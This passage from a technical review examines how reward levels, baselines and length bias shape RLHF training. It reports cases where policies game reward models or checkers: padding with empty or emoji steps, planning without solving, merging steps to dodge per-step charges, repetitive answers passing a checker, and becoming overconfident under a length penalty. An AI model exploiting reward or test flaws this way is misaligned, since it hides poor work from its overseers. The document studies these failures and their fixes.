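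The first run keeps the constant, and the three normalised runs remove it. Answers in the first run were about as long as those in the second and third, so removing the constant made little difference to length here, perhaps because it happened to be small. This comparison is not a clean test, because the first run also left the rewards unscaled, which gave them a different weight against the KL penalty than in the normalised runs.

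The position-based treatment also subtracts about the same total from a response of a given length as the overall-mean treatment does. log(p) averages −0.91 in a response of 30 phrases and −0.95 in one of 60, so the amount subtracted per phrase is close to b − w in both, which is roughly the mean over all phrases. Apart from the division by the standard deviation, the two treatments differ mainly in which parts of a response they reward. This supports Yin and colleagues' explanation of the higher win rate, but not one based on the overall level.

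The third run subtracted the mean score of the last phrases and produced the longest answers. But if scores rise towards the end of a response, as the low-scoring openings suggest, that mean is higher than the scores of most other phrases. Subtracting it would then make a typical phrase's score negative, which should shorten answers.

Another of their experiments changed the length of answers without changing any response's total reward. In the main runs, they split each phrase's reward evenly among its tokens. When they instead gave the whole reward to one token and zero to the others, answers grew from 2,257 to 2,666 characters. The timing of rewards matters because PPO computes a separate advantage for each token. The increase of 409 characters is larger than any difference between the four treatments in the table.

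Giving every token the full reward for its phrase shortened answers to 1,795 characters. Yin and colleagues found that very long texts usually contained a few phrases with very negative rewards. They suggest that repeating these rewards at every token penalizes long texts too strongly, while surrounding them with zeros weakens the penalty.

### A whole-response reward model applied to phrases

In one run, Yin and colleagues took an ordinary reward model, trained only to score finished responses, and used its output at the end of each phrase as that phrase's reward. This run produced the shortest answers in the study, averaging 691 characters, compared with 2,164 when the same kind of model scored only the finished response. The win rate fell from 29.1% to 6.5%.

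A negative level could explain this. In the reward model that Huang and colleagues examined, most outputs before the end token were between −4 and −7. If Yin and colleagues' model behaved similarly, a 30-phrase response would score well over 100 points lower than one that stopped immediately, because of outputs that the comparisons never constrained.

However, Yin and colleagues did not isolate the cause. The reward model's outputs partway through a response may also be poor guides to quality, and training on noisy rewards can make a language model worse in many ways. Repeating the run with a constant added to every phrase reward would help to distinguish the effect of the reward level from that of noise. If the level was responsible, a large enough constant should make the answers long again, even if they remained bad.

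The reverse substitution, which used the phrase-level model's average as a single score for the whole response, did little harm. Answers averaged 2,079 characters and won 28.2% of comparisons. In that run, any constant was added to the reward once per response.

### Positive scores for every reasoning step

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of only the finished response. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration that training on the sum of these scores can fail. They used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems, rewarding both a correct final answer and each step. Solutions became much longer, with many more steps, and accuracy collapsed.

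In one example, the model had to find the tenth term of a sequence. Its first steps were empty instructions such as "Find known numbers" and "Solve", which scored between 0.93 and 0.98. Later steps were each a single word or emoji and scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The total return was 146.42. Each step could earn at most 1, and a correct answer earned 5 in the paper's main settings, so the response must have had at least 142 steps.

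The process reward model learned from steps labeled 1 if correct and 0 if incorrect. To label a step, another model completed the solution eight times from that point, and the step counted as correct if any completion reached the right answer. The reward model's score estimates the probability that a step is correct, so it is never negative, and its level comes from the labels rather than from an unidentified constant.

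The labels could instead have been coded as +1 and −1. A score of 0.12 would then have become −0.76, and each emoji step would have reduced the language model's reward. "Solve" would have gone from 0.93 to 0.86, so writing it would still have increased the reward. The example therefore contains two separate faults. The reward model gave the emoji steps low scores, but they still added reward because of where zero was set. It also gave the empty instructions high scores, which no reasonable shift would correct without also penalising useful steps.

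Gao and colleagues proposed two remedies. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold η from each score and replaces anything above zero with zero:

reward = min( score − η, 0 )

With a threshold of 0.7, for example, scores of 0.98, 0.93 and 0.12 become 0, 0 and −0.58. Subtracting the threshold gives the emoji steps negative rewards. The cap prevents empty instructions from raising the total, since no step can receive more than zero, however high its score. Extra steps can only leave the total unchanged or reduce it, which creates a mild preference for fewer steps.

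The second remedy, Delta, rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score. The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step gets only the reward for a correct answer. If the first three steps of a four-step solution score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, their rewards are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.7. These add up to 0.9, the score of the first step. Adding a constant to every score raises this total by that constant only once, however many steps the solution has.

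However, the model still has a small incentive to continue. PPO credits each step with the sum of the rewards from that step onwards. Under Delta, this sum equals the step's own score, or zero for the last step. A model that could finish now therefore gains a little by writing one more step first, as long as that step scores above zero. The gain is at most 1, compared with 5 for a correct answer, and adding more steps does not increase it.

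The table gives accuracy on MATH, a standard set of maths problems. The model solved 24.9% of them before training. Results are for five passes through the training data unless stated otherwise.

| Step reward, added to the reward for a correct answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 30.6% |
| Raw scores, after one pass | 11.2% |
| Normalised scores, after two passes | 29.7% |
| Normalised scores, after five passes | 12.4% |
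| Clip | 30.3% |
| Delta | 30.7% |
| Clip, then Delta | 31.4% |

Clip and Delta prevented the collapse but added less than one percentage point to the accuracy reached without step rewards. Normalisation only delayed the collapse. Centring gives an average step a reward of zero, but a policy can still collect reward by writing many steps that score above average.

Gao and colleagues also added filler to an existing correct solution and compared the returns without any training. With raw scores, returns were much higher for solutions with nonsense steps at the end or a repeated step in the middle. The same was true with a penalty for each step, which amounts to a negative per-step offset. Filler still raises the return if the penalty is smaller than the filler step's score.

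The later paper *ExpRL* (Xiang, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) removes the constant completely by using differences between scores. A language model compares partial solutions with a reference solution and scores them from 0 to 1. Each segment's advantage is the score after it minus the score before it. The first segment has no earlier score, so *ExpRL* subtracts the final score instead. Adding a constant to every score changes none of these advantages. *ExpRL* still sets the reward to 0 for any response that exceeds the length limit, to stop the policy from gaining reward through overlong outputs.

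### Baselines that charge for each step

Subtracting a baseline normally removes a constant, but subtracting one at every step creates a new per-step offset. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) report an example in *Stop Summation*, which examines why training on process rewards often fails. They trained Qwen models on maths problems using a process reward model that had learned from human judgements of individual steps.

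Summing the step rewards made training collapse after about 25 updates. By update 80, the average score on five benchmarks had fallen to around 30, from 39.5 before training. The model had learned to plan solutions without carrying them out. For one trigonometry problem, it listed seven steps, such as combining constant terms, but calculated nothing. Planning steps received higher rewards than attempts at a solution, some of which were wrong, so the collapse was at least partly due to the difference in reward between kinds of step rather than the overall level of the rewards.

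Cheng and colleagues replaced the sum with the lowest step reward in the response. Adding c to every score raises the lowest score by c, regardless of the number of steps, and an extra step can never increase the minimum. In practice, they used a weighted sum that gives most of the weight to the lowest scores. The weights add up to one and depend only on differences between scores, so adding c to every score still raises the result by c. Training stayed stable for more than 200 updates. The model averaged 49.3 on the benchmarks with step rewards alone, and 53.3 when a tenth of the problems also had a reward for a correct final answer.

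Stability depended on the baseline. One version used the average reward per step in the other responses to the same prompt, and subtracted it at every step. Suppose this average is 0.1 and two responses each have a total reward of 0.6. After the subtraction, a response with two steps has 0.4 left, while one with six steps has 0. The model learned to write a single, extremely long step by leaving out the double line breaks that marked the boundaries between steps.

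With this baseline, too, the constant affects responses differently depending on their length. Suppose the other responses have five steps each. Adding 1 to every score raises each response's total by 1 and the average reward per step by 0.2. Subtracting that average at every step leaves a two-step response with a net gain of 0.6 and a ten-step response with a net loss of 1. Cheng and colleagues avoided the problem by subtracting an average once from each token's expected future reward instead of accumulating it over steps. They also divided by the maximum response length rather than the actual length.

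Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) observed the same collapse to one step in *ScalePRM*, using a reward from earlier work. In a solution with K steps, each correct step earned 1/K and each incorrect step −1/K. They explain that a single correct step earns a full point, while each correct step in a longer solution earns only a fraction of one. But the fractions in a fully correct solution also add up to 1, so this alone gives no reason to prefer a single step.

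The normalisation explains why training favoured solutions with fewer steps. It subtracted the average step reward, taken over all steps of the 16 solutions to a problem, from each step's reward before summing them. If that average is 0.1, a correct solution's total is 0.9 with one step and 0 with ten. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the scale of the totals but not their order. The reward model also tended to approve solutions written as a single step, which would have strengthened the effect.

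Another reward in the same paper had the opposite result. It gave 60% of the weight to the reward model's assessment of the whole solution and 40% to the share of steps it marked correct. During training, the language model began to split simple arithmetic into many small steps. Its solution to one problem grew from 19 steps after 80 updates to 39 after 270.

A per-step constant cannot explain this growth, because the reward averaged over steps instead of summing them. The number of steps still matters, because splitting the correct work into smaller steps dilutes an error. If one step is wrong, the share of correct steps is 94.7% in a solution with 19 steps and 97.4% in one with 39.

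Step counts also rose under a third reward, which reinforced only the correct steps in successful solutions and discouraged only the incorrect steps in failed ones. Rahman and colleagues found that their reward model marked few errors in long solutions, so a failed solution could receive much less of a penalty if it was long.

### Token rewards that are never positive

A language model's own probabilities can also serve as token rewards. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on demonstrations and then used the fine-tuned model's log-probability for each token as the reward for further training. A log-probability is never positive, so each additional token lowers the total reward or leaves it unchanged.

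Li and colleagues give a short proof that this reward favours stopping early. They assume that, at most points the policy reaches, the end token is at least as probable as any other next token. The penalty for stopping is then no larger than the penalty for the next token, and a response that continues also incurs a penalty for every later token. The policy therefore maximises its total reward by ending the response immediately.

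The conclusion doesn't need such a strong assumption, and the end token is rarely the most likely choice in the middle of a sentence. If the end token has a probability of one in a million at the start of a response, stopping there gives a reward of −13.8. A good response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 70%, gives about −35.7. The empty response gets the higher reward even though the fine-tuned model would almost never write it. The KL penalty could counteract this, but Li and colleagues gave it a weight of just 0.00001.

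Their remedy is to subtract the log-probability that an earlier version of the model, saved halfway through fine-tuning, gives to the same token:

reward = log π_SFT(token) − log π_half(token)

π_SFT is the fine-tuned model and π_half is the earlier version. A token's reward is positive if the second half of fine-tuning made that token more probable.

The team trained four models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and had GPT-4o compare each model's answers with those of the fine-tuned model it started from. A win rate of 50% means no improvement. On AlpacaEval prompts, the four models won 57–67% of comparisons with the subtraction and about 45–51% without it. On Arena-Hard, a harder set of prompts, they won 55–63% with it and 40–48% without it.

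These results fit the prediction of early stopping, but the paper reports no response lengths, so they do not confirm it. Besides changing the reward level, the subtraction gives each token its own baseline, which removes credit for words that any competent model would find likely.

Li and colleagues write that the subtraction cancels the length bias, but the subtraction may reverse the bias instead. Training starts from the fine-tuned model, and after the subtraction an average token in that model's own text earns a small positive reward, for the same reason that DPO's implicit reward tends to rise with length on text from the trained policy.

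### Separating the level from poorly scored filler

In most of these experiments, the model changed the quantity its reward counted. Gao and colleagues' model wrote more steps but left them almost empty, while Cheng and colleagues' model reduced its number of steps by removing line breaks from a long text. This is good evidence that models respond to the reward for one more step. But that reward combines the level of the scores with the reward model's estimate of the step's quality, and either can cause filler to increase the total reward.

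Several of the reward models rewarded filler too highly. Yin and colleagues show a text about earthquakes that repeats the same sentences. A token-level reward model still gave high rewards to parts of the second repetition, while their phrase-level model gave the repeated sentences low rewards. Even so, training with token rewards produced shorter answers than training with phrase rewards, averaging 1,940 characters against 2,257.

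Another weakness of process reward models that read from left to right is that they score each step without access to later steps. When Cheng and colleagues trained on process rewards alone, the model eventually learned to answer with "Thank you" or with nothing, even though they used the minimum of the step rewards instead of the sum. The reward model gave these openings high scores because a solution could still have followed.

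Answers can also grow when the main fault lies outside the step scores. In another of Cheng and colleagues' runs, an automatic checker accepted some long and highly repetitive answers as correct. Training collapsed within five updates of the first such answer. The process reward model did not flag the repetition, which its training data had not included.

A direct test would be to add several different constants to one process reward model's scores and train a policy with each, keeping the scale, baseline and timing of the rewards the same. If response length changed steadily with the constant, the level of the rewards would be causing the change. If filler steps scored as highly as useful ones, no constant would remove the filler without also discouraging the useful steps.

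## Length growth when each response gets one score

Responses also get longer in the ordinary case, where the reward model scores only the finished response. Adding the same constant once to each response's score should not cause this growth. It could come from a reward model that has learned to score longer responses higher, or from details of the training algorithm, such as how it averages the loss.

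The usual measurements of length bias cannot detect the offset, because adding 100 to every score changes neither the correlation between score and length nor how much scores rise during training. Evidence about the offset has to come from how each experiment used the scores.

### Early measurements with PPO

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three sets of comparisons. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to questions. Stack contains technical questions from Stack Exchange, with the preferred answer determined by upvotes. RLCD contains dialogues in which a language model wrote both responses, one of them after an instruction such as "generate unhelpful outputs".

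The team sorted responses into 20-token length bands and compared the scores before and after PPO within each band. Any gain within a band comes from something other than a shift to longer responses.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before PPO (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after PPO (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Correlation of score and length among responses to one prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
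| Share of the reward gain within length bands | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| The same share with a KL penalty three times as strong | 15% | 57% | 19% |

On WebGPT, nearly all the gain came from longer answers. The 2% is rough, because few answers after PPO were as short as those before it. The run with the stronger KL penalty produced answers of 120 tokens on average, which makes its 15% more reliable. On Stack, answers were close to the length limit from the start, so they had little room to grow.

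A correlation of 0.72 means length accounts for about half the variation in scores. Singhal and colleagues calculated this correlation among eight responses to the same prompt, so a prompt-dependent offset cannot have produced it.

The team then tried to stop responses from growing longer by changing PPO. A stronger KL penalty or replacing overlong responses in the batch cut the average WebGPT response from 230 tokens to between 120 and 127. A length penalty cut the average RLCD response from 94 tokens to 72. Several other combinations failed to raise the reward. Every successful change ended with a lower reward than standard PPO, and responses were still longer than before training.

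One of the changes removed the constant by subtracting a running average from the scores, then divided them by a running standard deviation. Answers shrank from 230 tokens to 128 on WebGPT, from 257 to 249 on Stack and from 94 to 82 on RLCD. Average scores before PPO were −0.45 on WebGPT, 0.05 on Stack and 4.4 on RLCD, so answers shortened most where the constant was small. If an inaccurate critic had made the constant affect length, the effect would most likely have appeared on RLCD, where the constant was largest.

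The division is a better explanation, because smaller rewards carry less weight against the KL penalty. The WebGPT run ended at 128 tokens and a score of −0.05, almost the same as the run with the stronger penalty, which ended at 120 tokens and −0.06. However, the experiment changed level and scale together, so it cannot separate their effects.

### The same reward model with different results

GRPO's group averaging removes the constant exactly, but answers can still get much longer. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, GRPO training on chat prompts doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers to Arena-Hard prompts, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens.

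The reward model's constant cannot explain this doubling, since it cancelled twice. The team first subtracted the score of a reference answer to the same prompt, then passed the difference through the logistic function, and GRPO then subtracted the group average. The first subtraction removes both c and b(x). It has to come before the logistic function, which would otherwise compress scores by different amounts depending on their level.

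Dividing the loss by response length may still have contributed to the length growth, because it would have weakened the training signal against long, below-average answers. The paper's formula for GRPO sums the loss over tokens without this division, but the training settings list only the software library, veRL, and not how it combined the token losses.

The paper instead blames the reward model's bias towards long answers, and its remedy is to multiply each reward by

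1 / ( 1 + α · length / average length in the group )

With this factor, Qwen3-8B's answers averaged 1,178 tokens and scored 92.8 on Arena-Hard, compared with 90.6 for plain GRPO. The extra length was therefore unnecessary for a high score. This result does not show what caused the extra length, because a reward for brevity can offset growth from any source.

The factor was also very weak. With α = 0.00133, a response of twice the average length lost only 0.13% more of its reward than one of average length. Such a small difference can matter because the logistic function turns high scores into nearly equal rewards. For example, leads of 5 and 6 points over the reference answer become rewards of 0.993 and 0.998. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which magnifies small differences within the group.

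Other runs with the same reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, had quite different results. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, used it in PPO runs that differed only in their training prompts. The table gives lengths on AlpacaEval, as averages for GRPO and medians for PPO:

| Starting model | Algorithm | Training prompts | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
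| Qwen3-4B | GRPO | Chat | 737 | 1,993 |
| Qwen3-8B | GRPO | Chat | 778 | 1,670 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | PPO | Chat | 668 | 729 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | PPO | Half maths, half chat | 668 | 665 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | PPO | Questions from many subjects | 668 | 528 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | PPO | Maths | 668 | 400 |

The reward model's overall constant is the same in every row, yet the change in length ranges from −40% to +170%. The prompt-dependent offset may differ between the sets of prompts, but it should cancel too in the PPO runs, which used no discounting, set λ to 1 and gave the reward at the last token. The GRPO runs also differ from the PPO runs in starting model and amount of training, and these causes cannot be separated using the table.

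For comparison, the same team trained two models with a verifier, which checks only whether the final answer is correct and so has no learned length coefficient. These models' median answer lengths on AlpacaEval were 434 and 440 tokens. Training with the reward model on maths prompts led to slightly shorter answers than these, while training with it on questions from many subjects led to longer ones.

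Whether responses get longer or shorter can depend on the statistic used. On Arena-Hard, the base model's answers had a median length of 613 tokens but a mean of 1,444, because a quarter of them reached the 4,096-token limit. After PPO on chat prompts, the median rose to 970 tokens while the mean fell to 1,062, mainly because only 1.4% of answers now reached the limit.

None of these runs added different constants to otherwise identical scores. The argument against the constant as an explanation for length growth relies on the algebra and on runs where answers grew substantially even though the training procedure had removed the constant.

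### Length bias in current reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models in *One Bias After Another*, four of them recent and near the top of the RewardBench2 leaderboard. They measured the correlation between score and length on RewardBench2, and how often each model scored a correct solution to a grade-school maths problem above a wrong one. The correct solutions averaged 171 words in a concise version and 477 in a verbose version, while the wrong ones averaged 184.

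| Reward model | Correlation of score and length | Accuracy, concise correct solution | Accuracy, verbose correct solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 0.61 | 49.5% | 83.7% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.47 | 79.3% | 67.5% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.37 | 81.2% | 56.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.30 | 84.9% | 71.0% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 75.2% | 67.7% |

The older model picked the correct solution no more often than chance unless that solution was longer, so it was rewarding length and not correctness. Developers trained the recent models on data curated to remove the preference for long answers, and these models now often score a wrong solution above a correct but wordy one. It is reasonable to score a solution lower for padding, but not so much lower that a wrong solution beats it.

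The recent models' scores still correlate positively with length in the first column, partly because this correlation pools different prompts and so includes the offset b(x). Suppose two essays written for one prompt, of 400 and 500 tokens, both score 4, and two answers to a factual question, of 20 and 40 tokens, both score 2. The correlation over all four is 0.99, although the score doesn't rise with length on either prompt. A policy can't use such a correlation to raise its reward because it doesn't choose its prompts.

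Measurements on AlpacaEval prompts suggest that this effect is large. Across five reward models, the correlation averaged 0.32 in size when Lamparth and colleagues pooled the prompts, but only 0.10 when Fein and colleagues measured it within prompts. The within-prompt figure is far below the 2023 figures of 0.55 to 0.72, although the responses and prompts also differ.

A small correlation can still matter under optimisation. Skywork-Llama-8B has the lowest pooled correlation of the five reward models, yet answers on AlpacaEval more than doubled in length in the GRPO runs that used it. Training moves a policy towards whichever long answers score well, and these may be rare in a fixed test set.

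### Where the length coefficient comes from

Reward models can learn to favour length because the winning response in a comparison is often the longer one. Singhal and colleagues found that the longer response won 56% of comparisons in WebGPT, 60% in Stack and 63% in RLCD. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a set of human comparisons of dialogues from Anthropic, the preferred response was longer in 58% of pairs and shorter in 40%.

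Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, attribute the bias largely to raters who prefer longer answers. Rater preference cannot fully explain it, because the strongest imbalance of the four is in RLCD, where nobody rated the responses. The link between length and winning in RLCD is an unintended result of how a language model wrote the good and bad examples.

These imbalances are modest, but the resulting correlations in 2023 were high. To find out why, Singhal and colleagues tracked the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's for each training pair as the reward model learned. For most pairs this gap stayed near zero. When it became large and positive, the preferred response was usually the longer one, and when the model was confidently wrong, it was usually the shorter one. Length was easier to learn than other signs of quality, so it dominated the scores.

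They then tested this explanation by discarding pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often at every size of length difference. The results varied:

- On Stack, the correlation with length fell from 0.55 to −0.09. PPO then shortened answers from 203 tokens to 148, whereas it had lengthened them to 257 with the original data. An AI judge preferred the shorter answers in 57% of comparisons.
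- On RLCD, the correlation barely moved, from 0.67 to 0.62, and answers still grew from 59 tokens to 82.
- On WebGPT, the correlation disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, little better than chance.

The Stack result is good evidence that a learned length coefficient caused the earlier growth, since the team changed the comparisons and kept the training method. The RLCD result shows that an equal number of wins does not always remove the coefficient. A lower correlation also does not guarantee shorter answers. Adding comparisons with responses taken from other prompts cut the RLCD correlation to 0.43, but answers grew to 112 tokens, compared with 94 on the original data.

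Part of the coefficient reflects real value, because a longer answer can contain more useful detail. Singhal and colleagues replaced the reward model with a formula that depends only on length:

reward = 1 − | length / L − 1 |

Here L is a target length between 120 and 250 tokens, and the 1 at the start is a constant added once to each response's score. An AI judge preferred answers produced after PPO with this reward to those from before PPO in 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. With learned reward models, the figures were 58%, 58% and 63%.

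Length alone did not determine the judge's preferences. On WebGPT, choosing the longest of eight answers from the original model gave a win rate of only 48%, even though those answers averaged 141 tokens, compared with 118 for the model trained for length. Removing the KL penalty from that training lengthened the answers to 167 tokens and gave a win rate of 53%. The team suggests that the penalty discourages repetitive filler, so the model has to reach the target length by being more descriptive.

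Later evidence also suggests that longer answers can be better for reasons other than length. In the 2026 comparison of reward models and verifiers, the model trained on chat prompts scored 79.4 on Arena-Hard, against 64.2 for the one trained with a verifier on maths. Adjusting for length and formatting lowered the scores to 77.0 and 62.8, which narrowed the gap only from 15.2 points to 14.2.

A single number only approximates how scores depend on length. Zhao and colleagues fitted a small neural network to predict a reward model's score from length alone. The predicted score rose almost linearly up to 100 tokens and more slowly up to 200, with no clear trend beyond that. They used fairly short dialogue responses, so the fit gives little guidance about a policy that writes 2,000-token responses.

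### Removing length from the score

If a learned length coefficient makes answers longer, removing it should make them shorter. Best-of-n sampling is a clean test of this because it uses only the order of scores within a prompt, which no offset can change.

*ODIN* gives the reward model two output heads, one for quality (r_Q) and one for length (r_L). The sum of their outputs has to predict the comparisons, and an extra term in the loss separates them:

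| corr(r_Q, length) | − corr(r_L, length)

Minimizing this pushes the correlation of r_Q with length towards zero and that of r_L towards one. Reinforcement learning then uses only r_Q. Adding a constant to the scores doesn't change their correlation with length, so this procedure removes the link with length but leaves the level of the scores as arbitrary as before. With both PPO and ReMax, a simpler algorithm, an AI judge scored policies trained on r_Q higher at a given length than policies trained on an ordinary reward model.

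Zhao and colleagues use their fitted curve in a similar way. They continue training the reward model on comparisons while penalising any correlation between its scores and the curve's predictions. They compared both methods with an ordinary reward model, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and best-of-8 sampling:

| Reward model | Accuracy when the preferred response is longer | Accuracy when it is shorter | Average length of selected responses | Length-controlled win rate |
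|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.1% | 58.7% | 170 tokens | 70.3% |
| ODIN | 78.7% | 60.0% | 123 tokens | 71.6% |
| Fitted curve | 71.2% | 67.4% | 146 tokens | 72.8% |

Both methods shortened the selected responses without lowering their quality. The offset doesn't affect best-of-n sampling, so the change must come from how the reward models ranked responses to the same prompt. The team also used each reward model to relabel comparisons for DPO, where the labels again depend only on which of two scores is higher. After DPO training, answers averaged 180 tokens with the ordinary reward model, 175 with ODIN and 140 with the fitted curve.

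Fein and colleagues changed existing reward models without retraining them. A reward model turns the text into a long list of numbers, h, from which its last layer calculates the score. The team averaged h over verbose correct solutions and over concise ones, and took the difference between the averages as a "length direction", p, scaled to length one. They then removed that direction before the last layer:

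h_new = h − (p · h) p

Removing one direction cut the older DeBERTa model's correlation with length on RewardBench2 from 0.61 to 0.07. In AllenAI-Llama-8B, which had given wordy solutions lower scores, accuracy on verbose correct solutions rose from 56.2% to 75.5%. Averaged over the five models, the accuracy of best-of-64 sampling on maths problems rose slightly, from 62.1% to 62.8%. The removal weakened both a preference for length and a preference for brevity, which is direct evidence that the models' scores depended on that direction.

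A length correction can fail if it doesn't separate the effect of length from the prompt-dependent offset. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2025) proposed local regression, which estimates the usual score at each length from responses of similar length and subtracts it. When Lamparth and colleagues retested this method on AlpacaEval, the average pooled correlation between length and score fell from 0.32 to 0.04. Within prompts, however, the four recent reward models gave lower scores to longer responses after the correction, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before. Length-controlled win rates fell for two reward models and rose for two others.

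The earlier essay example shows how this can happen. A straight line fitted to the scores of its four answers rises by about 0.0046 points per token. Subtracting that line puts the 500-token essay 0.46 points below the 400-token essay, although their original scores were equal. The offset b(x) has no effect on length by itself, but the correction turns it into a penalty for long answers. Subtracting each prompt's average score and average length before fitting the line would avoid the error.

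Clipping can also make the constant matter. *ODIN* tested this common safeguard, which limits scores to a range from −k to k before training, and found that some values of k helped but a strict limit of 1 could hinder learning. If a short response scores 4.4 and a long one scores 5.5, clipping with k = 5 reduces the long response's lead from 1.1 to 0.6. If both scores were 4.4 lower, the lead would stay at 1.1 after clipping. A limit that suits one reward model may therefore be wrong for another whose scores are generally higher or lower.

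### Side effects of a length penalty

Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and the same Skywork reward model as in the Qwen3 runs, but subtracted a penalty for length:

reward = score − λ · tokens / 100

Each response still got a single reward, but this penalty is equivalent to an offset of −λ/100 per token. The experiment set λ to 0, 4 and 8, giving offsets of 0, −0.04 and −0.08, and kept the reward model and other settings the same. Each value of λ had four runs with different random seeds. Average length fell from 204 tokens without the penalty to 170 with the strongest one. This directly tests an offset whose total grows with response length. As the theory predicts, group averaging did not cancel it.

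The answers also changed in ways the penalty did not target. The model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while the share of TriviaQA questions it answered correctly fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also predicted less reliably whether an answer was right. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the decline.

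Lamparth and colleagues call this "reward bias substitution". When a correction reduces the reward for one bias, training exploits another that is correlated with it. Expressions of doubt take up tokens, and at λ = 8, ten tokens lower the score by 0.8 points. The reward model also penalises doubt. When Fein and colleagues began correct answers with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure", its accuracy fell by 27 percentage points.

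The experiment does not show that overconfidence caused the lost accuracy. Shorter answers may also leave out reasoning that helps the model recall a fact, which would lower accuracy on open questions regardless of how much confidence the model expressed.

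## Tests of centring and normalisation

A length penalty changes how a response's reward depends on its length. Practitioners more often adjust only the level of the scores, by subtracting an average. This can't remove a learned preference for long answers, as the table shows for a reward model that adds 0.01 points per token:

| Response | Raw score | Minus the overall average | Minus the prompt's average |
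|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe request, 100 tokens | 5 | 3 | −1 |
| Recipe request, 300 tokens | 7 | 5 | +1 |
| Legal question, 200 tokens | −3 | −5 | −1 |
| Legal question, 400 tokens | −1 | −3 | +1 |

Subtracting the overall average of 2 removes the global constant c but leaves the recipe answers 8 points above the legal ones. Subtracting each prompt's average also removes the prompt-dependent offset b(x). In every column, the longer response to each prompt still scores 2 points higher than the shorter one.

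### Subtracting one average from every score

Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI set the average score of human-written summaries to zero in their 2020 summarisation project, and Ouyang and colleagues later did the same with demonstrations for InstructGPT. Huang and colleagues reproduced the procedure by training a reward model, scoring the reference summaries in the fine-tuning data, and using the average score to set the bias in the model's head.

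This removes c but not b(x). The same 6.9-billion-parameter reward model scored the human summary of one Reddit post at −1.7 and that of another at +1.3. Comparisons within each post cannot show whether this gap reflects better writing or a different b(x).

After PPO, summaries were still generally longer than those of the fine-tuned model, though GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred them at every length. Centring didn't prevent over-optimisation either. In two runs, 1-billion-parameter models moved far from the reference model and earned high rewards, but the judge preferred their summaries to the human ones less than 20% of the time. Some of these summaries ran whole sentences together without spaces. The paper has no matching runs without centring, so these results show only that centring is not enough to prevent longer summaries or over-optimisation.

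Ziegler and colleagues centred on the original language model's own responses and also fixed the scale. In a blog post about OpenAI's 2019 code, Huang and colleagues describe how it scores a sample of these responses, measures their mean μ and standard deviation σ, and then replaces every score r with

r / σ − μ / σ

With a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, a score of 5 becomes 1. The code does this before and after training the reward model. Like reference-answer centring, it removes c but not b(x). The division also changes how much the score weighs against the KL penalty, so it can affect length even though the subtraction cannot. (The normaliser that Yin and colleagues used for phrase rewards works in a similar way, with a separate mean for each position in the response.)

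Other programs subtract the current batch's mean reward from each response's reward, as the code in RLHF Book's *Lecture 4* does. This again removes only c when the batch mixes prompts. The lecture also gives code for the leave-one-out baseline, which removes both c and b(x).

### Centring the reward model during training

A reward model can also learn a fixed level for its scores. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small multiple of (r₁ + r₂)² to the loss. This term depends only on the sum of a pair's scores, so it can shift both scores without changing the difference between them. For example, scores of 1.2 and 0.2 become 0.5 and −0.5, and the predicted preference stays at 73%.

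Since the term applies to each pair separately, it removes b(x) as well as c, at least on the training prompts. On new prompts, the level depends on how well the model generalises. The term can also slightly shrink the differences between scores when a prompt has several responses. If three responses score 1, 0 and −1, the pairs have sums of 1, 0 and −1, and every sum would be zero only if all three scores were zero. The effect is small at the weight of 0.01 that Hugging Face recommends for TRL.

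The centring term doesn't remove a length coefficient. Suppose a reward model adds 0.01 points per token, and the scores in a pair differ only because one response is 200 tokens longer. The term moves the scores to +1 and −1, so the longer response still scores 2 points higher.

Eisenstein and colleagues' results agree with this. Their policies wrote summaries that were too verbose when trained for summary quality and too short when trained for factual accuracy. The centring term fixed the level of the quality reward models, while the accuracy reward models had a fixed level because they learned from labels on individual examples rather than from comparisons. The errors in length still went in opposite directions, which suggests that they were caused by what each model rewarded. However, the experiment had no run without the centring term, so it does not measure the term's effect on length.

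Centring also left large disagreements between reward models. The team trained 25 reward models per task and size, from five pretraining runs with five fine-tuning seeds each. The models were almost equally accurate, but two models from different pretraining runs disagreed on which of 16 responses was best more than half the time. An offset cannot cause such a disagreement, because it never changes which response to a prompt scores highest.

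Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, proposed a weaker constraint, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation. It adds a penalty proportional to the square of the average score in a batch:

( average of all chosen and rejected scores in the batch )²

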